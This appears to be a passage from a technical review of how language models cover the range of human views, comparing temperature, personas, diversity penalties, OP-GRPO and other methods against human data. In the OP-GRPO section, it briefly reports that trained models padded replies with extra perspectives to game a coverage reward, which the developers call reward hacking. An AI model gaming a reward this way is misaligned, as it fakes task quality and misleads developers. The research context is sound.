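Raising the temperature can greatly increase models' coverage and still leave them far behind people. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. The models suggested uses for a rope, listed ten words as different in meaning as possible, and wrote Harry Potter stories of 200 to 250 words. The design follows nearly every step of the procedure above, although none of the tasks involves giving an opinion.

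For each task, Yang and colleagues divided human responses at random into a reference half and a held-out half. There were 2,000 responses in each half for the rope and the stories, and 500 for the word lists. They turned all the responses into embeddings and chose a radius, the median distance from a reference response to its fifteenth-nearest neighbour. They then calculated two scores:

*coverage = share of reference responses with a model output inside the radius*

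*in-range rate = share of model outputs with a reference response inside the radius*

In one illustration, people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model covers three of the four human ideas because its cattle suggestion matches two of them. Two of its three outputs are in range.

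The table gives the averages for the five models, repeated over 50 random splits of the human responses.

| Task and measure | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope uses: coverage | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.889 |
| Rope uses: in-range rate | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Word lists: coverage | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.894 |
| Word lists: in-range rate | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
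| Stories: coverage | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.885 |
| Stories: in-range rate | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.899 |

Coverage more than doubled for the rope and the word lists, but even at a temperature of 1.0 it was only 56 to 62 percent of what an equal number of people achieved. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

A penalty that lowers the in-range rate from 0.97 to 0.90 has not necessarily done any harm. Yang and colleagues describe outputs outside the range as arguably less useful, but one in ten of the held-out people's rope uses also fell outside it. At both temperatures, the models were in range more often than people were. A model could score a perfect 1 by repeating the most ordinary human response 2,000 times, so the sensible target is the held-out people's rate.

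### The shortfall at the edges

Yang and colleagues also ranked the reference responses from most central to most peripheral by how close they were to other responses. People covered less of the outermost 30 percent than they did of the full set, but models fell much further behind. These results are for the best combination of model and temperature on each of the three tasks, and all three combinations used a temperature of 1.0.

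| Task | People's coverage at the edge | Model's coverage at the edge | Model as a share of people, edge | Model as a share of people, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope uses | 0.674 | 0.274 | 41% | 70% |
| Word lists | 0.647 | 0.153 | 24% | 75% |
| Stories | 0.620 | 0.256 | 41% | 62% |

Generating more responses did not help the models catch up with people. When the model's sample and the people's sample each grew from 200 rope uses to 2,000, the model's coverage at the edge fell from 51 to 41 percent of people's, as people kept adding responses that the model did not reach.

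Mixing models also gave limited gains. A mixture of all ten combinations of model and temperature, with the same total number of outputs, beat the best single combination only on the word lists, by 0.01. With ten times as many outputs as people, the mixture reached only 79 to 89 percent of people's coverage.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared, for each combination, the average distance between the model's own outputs, which many diversity rewards try to increase, with the model's coverage relative to people. The rank correlation was 0.69 for rope uses and 0.66 for word lists, but only 0.35 for stories. With two other encoders, the correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. Variety among a model's outputs is therefore a useful hint about its coverage, but one model can be more varied than another and still cover less of what people write. Each correlation is based on only ten combinations.

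"Edge" here refers to distance between embeddings, which Yang and colleagues warn does not measure how common a view is in society. A test for minority perspectives needs a count of how many people hold each view.

The matches are also approximate. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of responses. For rope uses, they found 77 percent of the pairs counted as covered clearly similar, compared with 23 percent of the others. For stories, only 52 percent of the covered pairs clearly shared a theme, and only 32 percent clearly shared an event. Coverage also depends heavily on the radius. For rope uses, average coverage relative to people was 21 percent with a small radius and 76 percent with a large one. The models had lower coverage than people at every radius and with all three encoders, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

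Reading the responses a model misses can reveal patterns that a score doesn't show. At a temperature of 1.0, one Qwen model covered 1,085 of the 2,000 reference stories. Of the stories it covered, 89 percent named a character from the original Harry Potter books, compared with 60 percent of those it missed. The missed stories were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter world, and they contained more sentence fragments. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which required a complete short story, while the human texts came from a fan-fiction archive with its own conventions.

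The story runs included a repetition penalty, but it acts only within a single story and was fixed at 1.1 in every run, so these results don't show how a diversity penalty would change coverage.

### Many topics, few perspectives

A model can mention nearly every topic people mention and still combine those topics in the same few ways. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. They grouped sentences from human reviews into topics, such as a plot's pace or disappointment with an ending. They then described each review by its mix of topics and sorted each book's mixes into five groups, which they call perspectives.

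Five models wrote reviews under three conditions: a temperature of 0.7, a temperature of 1.5, and a persona, meaning a short description of the person whose review the model should write. The table shows the percentage of human topics and perspectives each model covered.

| Model | Topics, 0.7 | Topics, 1.5 | Topics, personas | Perspectives, 0.7 | Perspectives, 1.5 | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
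| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 51.9 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |

With personas, Gemini covered almost every topic but only a third of the perspectives, the lowest share of any model in that condition. Held-out human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives. Measuring only topic coverage would have missed this gap.

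The higher temperature raised both kinds of coverage for every model, though Gemini's coverage of perspectives barely increased. Personas worked better than the higher temperature for three models, but not for the two OLMo models. Neither method came close to people's coverage of perspectives.

Some of that gap may come from sample size. Majer and colleagues held out 500 human reviews per book but generated only 100 with each model, so rare perspectives had fewer chances to appear in the models' reviews. They also represent each perspective as a mix of topics, so a reviewer who praises certain aspects of a book could fall into the same group as one who condemns them.

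The star ratings avoid both problems. Human ratings averaged 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.30, while GPT-4.1 mini's averaged 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.57. Personas lowered the model's average to 3.48, almost the same as the human average, but raised its standard deviation only to 0.70. With personas, the model was about as critical as the average reader but still produced too few of the very harsh and very enthusiastic reviews that people write, a shortfall that coverage misses.

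### Opinions in simulated surveys

Companies and researchers also use language models to imitate survey respondents and focus groups, where missing opinions matter directly. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared ways to make these simulations more varied, using seven chat models and 100 open-ended questions from real users. Yao used a language model to extract the individual opinions from each answer, then measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

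Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect, as did an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Giving each answer a one-sentence occupation, such as elementary school teacher, increased the distance about 2.5 times as much as assigning a personality, the best of the simple alternatives. These results make an occupation prompt a stronger baseline than temperature for judging a diversity penalty, and it is just as simple. Yao applied no frequency or presence penalty, so the study doesn't show how an occupation prompt compares with either.

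How the model produced its opinions also mattered. Yao compared interviews, in which a simulated person answered follow-up questions, with group discussions among five simulated people. On average, 79 percent of the kinds of opinion found in one had no close match in the other, compared with about 30 percent for two random halves of the same set of answers. Combining the results of both methods therefore covered a wider range of opinions than choosing the better one.

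The study had no human opinions to compare with, so it cannot show whether real people hold the extra opinions or how many do, as Yao acknowledges.

### How groups are portrayed

A model can express a view more often and still portray the people who hold it as all alike. This matters most when the model speaks as or about members of a particular group, and adding detail to a persona can make it worse. When Yao added a name, age, race, gender and location to personas that had only an occupation, opinions became less varied on three of the seven models. Yao suggests that the extra attributes may trigger stereotypes. In a small blind comparison, people judged the detailed version broader 29 percent of the time and the occupation-only version broader 38 percent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

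Older studies tested whether more randomness reduces flattening. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared models' answers with those of people from the groups the models were imitating. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve the flattening. Its text had become incoherent by a temperature of 1.4, and its answers still did not match the variety of people's answers on measures of meaning.

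Randomness can also help one group more than another. Lee's *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (2025) compared stories about people of different races and genders. Changing the temperature and top-p affected the gap in variety between racial groups differently from the gap between women and men. A developer who checked only race could therefore miss a problem with gender.

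Tests should report how favourably a model describes each group as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can shrink while every group fares worse. It would disappear entirely if the text were completely random. Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness...*, found that disparities between groups shrank as text became more random, but that settings which produced more varied text also produced more negative text. Suppose a model describes one group favourably in 80 percent of its answers and another in 60 percent. If more randomness lowers these figures to 55 and 50 percent, the gap falls from 20 points to 5, yet the model describes both groups less favourably.

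These results come from GPT-4 and earlier models, so they are not a guide to current ones. The study designs are still useful, and a developer could repeat the studies on a current open-weight model, replacing the temperature setting with a diversity penalty.

A model can also match a population overall while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall share of 50 percent, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. In their review of research available by mid-October 2026, they found no study meeting their criteria that measured Overton pluralism separately for a country or a subgroup.

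To test how a penalty affects a group, a developer can collect open-ended answers from the group's members, have the model answer as a member the same number of times, and compare how varied the two sets are. Members should then rate whether they recognise themselves or people they know in the model's answers, without being told which penalty setting produced them. Small groups need particular care, because an estimate from 20 people can easily be off by 20 percentage points.

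The model's answers should vary as much as the group's own views, which may not vary much. If nine in ten members agree on a question, about nine in ten of the model's answers should take that majority's position. A penalty that spreads the answers evenly across several positions exaggerates the group's disagreements.

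## Comparing the penalty with methods that specify what to cover

Some methods use information about people's views that a diversity penalty lacks. A developer can ask a model for answers that reflect different values, reward it for matching a list of views, or train a separate model for each community. A fair comparison with the penalty shows how much coverage this information adds.

### Keeping the conditions equal

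The number of answers alone can decide a comparison. If 10 percent of ordinary answers to the car question support the fee, a set of twenty from the same method is about twice as likely as a set of five to include one that does. Each method should therefore give the user the same number of answers.

Length also matters, because a reply of 900 words has room for more views than one of 300. The developer can set a word limit for the whole response set, or measure coverage at several lengths. If one method returns a single long reply and another returns five short ones, the same summarising model can merge the five into one reply of equal length.

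The compute a method uses includes generating text that users never see, such as the unused answers in a selection pool. If six models write comments and a seventh merges them, the system uses seven generations, so developers should also allow seven when testing the penalty. Training takes additional compute that is worthwhile only over many questions, and developers should report it separately.

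The comparison should also use the same underlying model and a similar amount of tuning for each method. A baseline prompt should specify the kind of view that the test counts. If a method trains the model on a list of reference views, the test should use views from another source. Otherwise, the trained model will have an advantage that it may lose on new questions.

A good test would include four versions:

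| Version | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Nothing |
| Diversity penalty | A similarity measure and a strength |
| General request for different values | The kind of difference |
| Request or reward based on a list | The views themselves |

The studies below each cover only part of this comparison.

### Asking one model for different values

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to specify more of what the outputs should cover. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, as part of Community Alignment, a project at Meta. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four answers to each.

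Most of the answer sets varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in every country.

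Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell in the same range.

That comparison leaves out every case where someone chose the fourth answer, a standard reply from Llama 3.3 70B. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. The standard reply usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so the survey doesn't show that most people dislike what models write by default. But many people preferred kinds of answers that models rarely write.

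The researchers also looked at sets of four answers, the most that annotators usually see when developers collect preferences. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, only 15 percent of sets contained an answer with traditional values and 30 percent contained one with survival values. The researchers then asked a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values, although neither appears in the instruction. These figures are averages across models.

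A rough way to measure this gain is to estimate how many ordinary samples would match it. If every prompt and model had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, 15 percent coverage from four answers would imply a chance of about 4 percent per answer, and ordinary sampling would need about 23 answers to reach 60 percent. For survival values, it would need about nine to reach 53 percent. The chances surely differ between prompts, so the number of answers needed is probably higher in both cases.

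Zhang and colleagues call their approach negatively correlated sampling, meaning that once a set contains one type of answer, similar answers become less likely to be added. The prompt has this effect because the model writes all four answers in one text and can take the earlier ones into account. A determinantal point process has the same property, so the prompt and the penalty both make similar answers less likely to appear together. Zhang and colleagues did not test a penalty. By the calculation above, a penalty would have to select from about 23 sampled answers to have the same chance of finding a traditional one, and its similarity measure would still have to rate that answer as different.

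Raising the temperature did not consistently increase coverage. The prompt also left 40 percent of sets without a traditional answer and 47 percent without a survival one. These exact figures are uncertain because the GPT-4o classifier agreed with the labels on hand-picked answers 80 to 84 percent of the time for the traditional dimension and 88 to 91 percent for survival.

Verbalized Sampling is a related method that prompts a model to list several answers with a probability for each. A program can then draw an answer according to those probabilities. This suits distributional pluralism better than a plain list, because a model that assigns the three car policies 70, 20 and 10 percent can supply answers in those proportions. But the probabilities are the model's own estimates, and only a survey can confirm them. When Tan and colleagues tried a prompt of this kind on mathematics problems,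 most of the added variety was in the wording, so the method needs the same coverage tests as a penalty.

### What later training can learn

Missing answers also limit what a model can learn from people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best secular reply, and the data won't show that they wanted a religious one. An annotator could choose a traditional answer in about 150 of 1,000 sets of four with 15 percent coverage, and in about 600 with 60 percent coverage.

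The researchers used prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about contested topics, to test the effect on training. They compared three sources of candidate answers: repeated samples from one model, samples from 21 models, and samples from one model following the diverse-values instruction. For each source, they tried to steer two Llama models towards each of the four values, using examples in the prompt, training on chosen answers, DPO and GRPO.

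When the training data came from either kind of ordinary sampling, the trained models beat the originals on the intended value only about as often as expected by chance. When it came from the diverse candidates, the methods that changed the model's weights won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. One model with a suitable prompt was therefore a better source of training data than 21 models sampled in the usual way.

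GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in this experiment and judged the results. The experiment therefore tests whether a preference can be learned from a set of candidates, but not whether people who hold that preference would be satisfied.

This result matters for diversity penalties because their quality score usually comes from a reward model trained on the same sort of comparisons. If annotators never saw a good traditional answer, the reward model has little basis for scoring one, and a quality gate could reject it. Developers might do more for minority perspectives by varying the candidate answers before people rate them than by adding a penalty to a reward model afterwards.

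Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, three of the four candidates came from a prompt of this kind and the fourth was an ordinary Llama reply.

### Rewarding matches with a list of views

A developer can also specify which views to cover. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* introduces OP-GRPO, which trains a model to give many perspectives in one reply even when the user doesn't ask for them. The model first lists the perspectives in a fixed format, then writes a readable summary. A program scores the list, and GRPO uses the score to update the model.

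The reference views come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with relevant values, rights and duties. A language model generated these views and people reviewed them. OP-GRPO's developers found that 16,123 of 31,028 situations contained at least one view that repeated another. They removed the repeats, had a second language model add views where too few remained, and had people check the additions. If both models overlooked a view, a response earns no reward for including it. The developers acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

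The program compares a reply with the references using an embedding model fine-tuned to detect when two perspectives make the same point. It masks frequent words from the prompt, which would otherwise make everything look similar. It then pairs a perspective with a reference only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. It removes the matched pairs and repeats until no more qualify.

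One-to-one matching prevents a single general statement from getting credit for several references. Suppose the list for the car question contains closing the centre, leaving it open and the fee, and a reply makes two arguments for closing and one for the fee. The first closing argument and the fee argument match their references. The second closing argument can then be paired only with leaving the centre open, which should earn it nothing. But an embedding model that places opposing views close together could still count that pair as a match.

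The program calculates two ratios:

*coverage = reference views matched ÷ reference views*

*uniqueness = distinct perspectives ÷ perspectives listed*

Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, in steps of 0.3, with the full amount at 80 percent. Uniqueness earns up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2. Leaving out formatting, and assuming that the matching works, three replies to the car question would score as follows:

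| Reply | Coverage reward | Uniqueness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arguments for closing, one for the fee | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| One argument for each of the three policies | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Three unrelated off-topic remarks | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If uniqueness were the only reward, the off-topic remarks would tie with the complete reply.

Uniqueness works like a diversity reward, except that it compares perspectives within one reply. The test below is still unusually relevant because it varies the strength of an explicit diversity term and measures coverage of listed views.

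### The weight test

The OP-GRPO experiments trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, with different weights on the two rewards. The test situations had either five or ten reference perspectives. A classifier measured coverage by estimating how likely a reply was to entail a reference perspective. A score of 54.6 is the average of these probabilities, in percent, and does not mean that the reply covered 54.6 percent of the perspectives.

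| Weight on coverage : uniqueness | Coverage score, five views | Uniqueness, five views | Coverage score, ten views | Uniqueness, ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 53.9 | 91.4 | 42.1 | 89.8 |
| 5:1 | 54.6 | 97.7 | 42.3 | 98.0 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 98.5 | 37.1 | 98.7 |
| 1:1 | 43.7 | 99.0 | 32.0 | 99.2 |

A small weight on uniqueness removed most of the repetition and left the coverage score about the same. Increasing that weight, by changing the ratio from 5:1 to 1:1, raised uniqueness by only 1.3 points on the five-view prompts and cut the coverage score by 10.9 points. On the ten-view prompts, the same change cut the coverage score by almost a quarter.

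The fall may occur because a heavy weight on uniqueness favours short lists. The formula gives a reply with a single perspective perfect uniqueness, and each added perspective may repeat an earlier one.

Without the uniqueness reward, replies also grew longer and longer after about 20 training steps, while with it their length levelled off. The coverage reward subtracts nothing for a perspective that matches no reference, so a model can improve its chance of a match by adding more perspectives. The developers describe this as reward hacking. The uniqueness reward discourages repeats but not distinct opinions that nobody holds. A reward for precision, which PluralEval measures, would discourage those too.

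Accurate matching mattered even more than the weights. With the 5:1 weights, removing one-to-one matching alone lowered the coverage score on five-view prompts from 54.6 to 39.4, and replacing the fine-tuned embedding model with a general one alone lowered it to 42.0. Making both changes lowered it to 30.1.

The weight test includes no version with uniqueness alone, so it doesn't show how well the penalty works as a baseline. It also covers only one small model. Its results support using a light diversity term alongside a direct reward for coverage.

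### OP-GRPO against prompted models

The trained 3-billion-parameter model had an average coverage score of 46.7 across all test situations. Without the training, the same model scored 27.2 when a prompt asked for multiple perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with that prompt.

These conditions favoured the trained model. The prompt suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, while the references were values, rights and duties. The trained model had learned from thousands of situations in the same collection. A fairer prompt would have specified values, rights and duties and included a few examples.

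The trained models' summaries averaged 314 to 349 tokens, compared with 897 for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, given the same prompt. The shorter figures leave out the list that comes before each summary, which is about as long in the sample replies. The trained models therefore reduce reading time more than they reduce computation.

A second test used the version of OvertonBench with altered instructions for the judge. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports these scores:

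| Model | Prompted for several perspectives | Trained with OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | not trained |

The training helped all three small models on views that came from people, which is better evidence than the first test provided. GPT-5.4 still did slightly better with only a prompt. A developer who uses a strong model should therefore try a prompt before building a list of views and training on it.

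### A model or a set of instructions for each perspective

Modular Pluralism divides the work among several models. In the version compared with OP-GRPO, smaller models each comment on a question, and a larger model, Qwen3 14B, merges the comments into one reply. The smaller models are trained on six collections of text with distinct perspectives. This makes the choice of perspectives visible, and a developer who finds a community missing can train one more small model instead of retraining the whole system. The larger model can still drop a view or reduce it to half a sentence when it merges the comments.

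Modular Pluralism matched GPT-5.4 on the machine-generated references, with a coverage score of 39.2. But it scored 0.389 on the OvertonBench questions, behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS with a prompt. The systems used different underlying models, so these results don't isolate the effect of the design. To compare it fairly with a penalty, the developer would have Qwen3 14B write six answers itself, select a varied subset, and merge them with the same instructions and word limit.

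Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, combine perspectives at every word instead. Their pluralistic decoding runs the same model several times, each time with written feedback from one perspective. For each possible next word, the program calculates:

*score = (1 + α) × log-probability with feedback − α × log-probability without it*

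It adds these scores across perspectives, giving more weight to those under which the model is less certain, and turns the result into probabilities. The formula amplifies the changes that feedback makes. Suppose the model gives "close" a probability of 0.70 and "charge" 0.05, and feedback from a supporter of the fee changes these to 0.30 and 0.40. The feedback alone makes "charge" 1.3 times as likely as "close". With α at 1, the formula makes it about 25 times as likely before the program adds the scores from the other perspectives.

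On questions from international opinion surveys, this method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.345 to 0.245 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.414 to 0.239 for Gemma 2 9B. Luo and colleagues did not report results for a simpler way of combining the same feedback, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement. The method also requires written feedback for every perspective, which a language model supplied for these survey questions. It works only where the developer can see the model's word probabilities.

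### An entropy reward tested on coverage

Direct tests of an explicit diversity term against coverage are scarce. Besides the OP-GRPO weight test, there is one in Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*. Their method, POPE, learns from existing answers that people have rated, for example with votes. Each answer contributes:

*(probability under the model ÷ probability under its source) × (rating − ln probability under the model)*

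The first factor corrects for answers that were not generated by the model being trained. The last term is an entropy bonus, which adds 0.7 for an answer with probability 0.5 and 3.0 for one with probability 0.05, regardless of content. Huang and colleagues average log-probabilities over an answer's length so that long answers do not seem unlikely because of their length alone.

In a controlled test, Huang and colleagues measured the share of reference answers that had a close match among the model's outputs. The share was 0.503 before training, 0.551 after POPE, 0.449 after training on the best answers, and 0.469 after DPO. However, GPT-4o had written the references in five styles, including academic, poetic and humorous ones, so a model could cover all five by giving the same opinion in each style.

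The researchers also used human-written reviews of films, music and games. POPE covered roughly 10 to 15 percent more of these reviews than DPO did, in relative terms. This comparison is closer to a test of human views, but it leaves out the untrained model, so we can't tell whether POPE improved on it.

Huang and colleagues did not train a version of POPE without the entropy bonus, so their results don't show how much the bonus contributed. The effect on quality varied by model. On Amazon film reviews, Llama 3's relevance score fell from 57.7 to 48.4 and its helpfulness score from 29.2 to 25.5, while its share of distinct two-word phrases barely changed. Phi-3.5 improved on all three measures. Anyone repeating the test should add a run with the bonus set to zero and use references that differ in position as well as style.

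### Tracking the topics that disappear

*Narrowing the Horizon* tracks each topic separately instead of relying on one coverage figure. The researchers asked eight families of open models for the best solution to climate change, using 64 versions of the prompt and 50 answers to each. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics and compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

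Renewable energy gained the most, with odds of appearing about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in smaller base models. An increase of that size in the odds would take a topic from 30 percent of the base model's answers to about 95 percent. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became less common. On poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining for workers became more common after post-training, while reform of landlords' practices became rarer.

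The researchers tried two remedies other than a diversity penalty. They prompted the model to brainstorm very different solutions before it answered, and they tested ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions. Both remedies increased diversity, as measured by the average distance between the solutions' embeddings.

The topic counts were less encouraging. With brainstorming, the models defaulted to renewable energy less often and mentioned a few neglected topics again, but mentions of social approaches and alternative economic systems stayed close to zero in most cases. Clean transport became rarer. ClimateGPT stayed closer to the base models' range of topics, although it too suppressed or promoted some of them. The study included only one specialised model, so something other than specialisation could explain this closer match.

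The neglected topics can also differ between models. Mentions of nuclear power became rarer in the open models' outputs after training, but were much more common in outputs from a group of low-cost models from leading developers, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku. A fixed instruction to mention nuclear power would have helped with the open models but added little for the low-cost group.

A developer could test a penalty with the same counts by comparing topics with it off and on. The base model is a convenient reference point, but it does not represent public opinion or scientific merit. Post-training may have removed some topics for good reasons. The researchers warn that simply maximising diversity could bring back harmful material, and that someone must decide which missing topics are valuable.

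### Who chooses the views

The plain penalty avoids part of that decision. It requires no survey or catalogue, so a developer can apply it to a question that nobody anticipated. It can also bring out a view that a catalogue would have left out. The OP-GRPO weight test supports its most modest use, since a lightly weighted term against repetition made replies less redundant without lowering the coverage score.

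Naming the views to cover gives more control than a diversity penalty, but whoever writes the list decides what can count as covered. OP-GRPO's references sort opinions into values, rights and duties, so an argument for the fee based on traffic engineering may not fit any of them. Modular Pluralism represents the communities whose texts its developers collected. Even an instruction as broad as "diverse values" prioritizes differences in values over differences in experience or expertise.

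Developers can let other people influence the list. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe the answer they wanted if none of the available answers suited them, and the researchers used these replies to check which values mattered most. They concede that they may still have missed some values, and the smaller study's samples were not representative. Lists also go out of date as opinions change.

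A developer who uses a penalty still has to choose a similarity measure, and that choice can determine whether the fee appears in a third of the answers or in none. The choice is harder for outsiders to see than a published list of views. A resident can read the list and point out that a view is missing, which is much harder to do with an embedding model.

The two approaches can be combined in one set of responses. If a model gives four answers, the developer could use three for views from the list and choose the fourth by penalising similarity to those three, subject to a quality check. People from the relevant population could then review the fourth answers, and the developer would add to the list any that these reviewers recognise as a real view.
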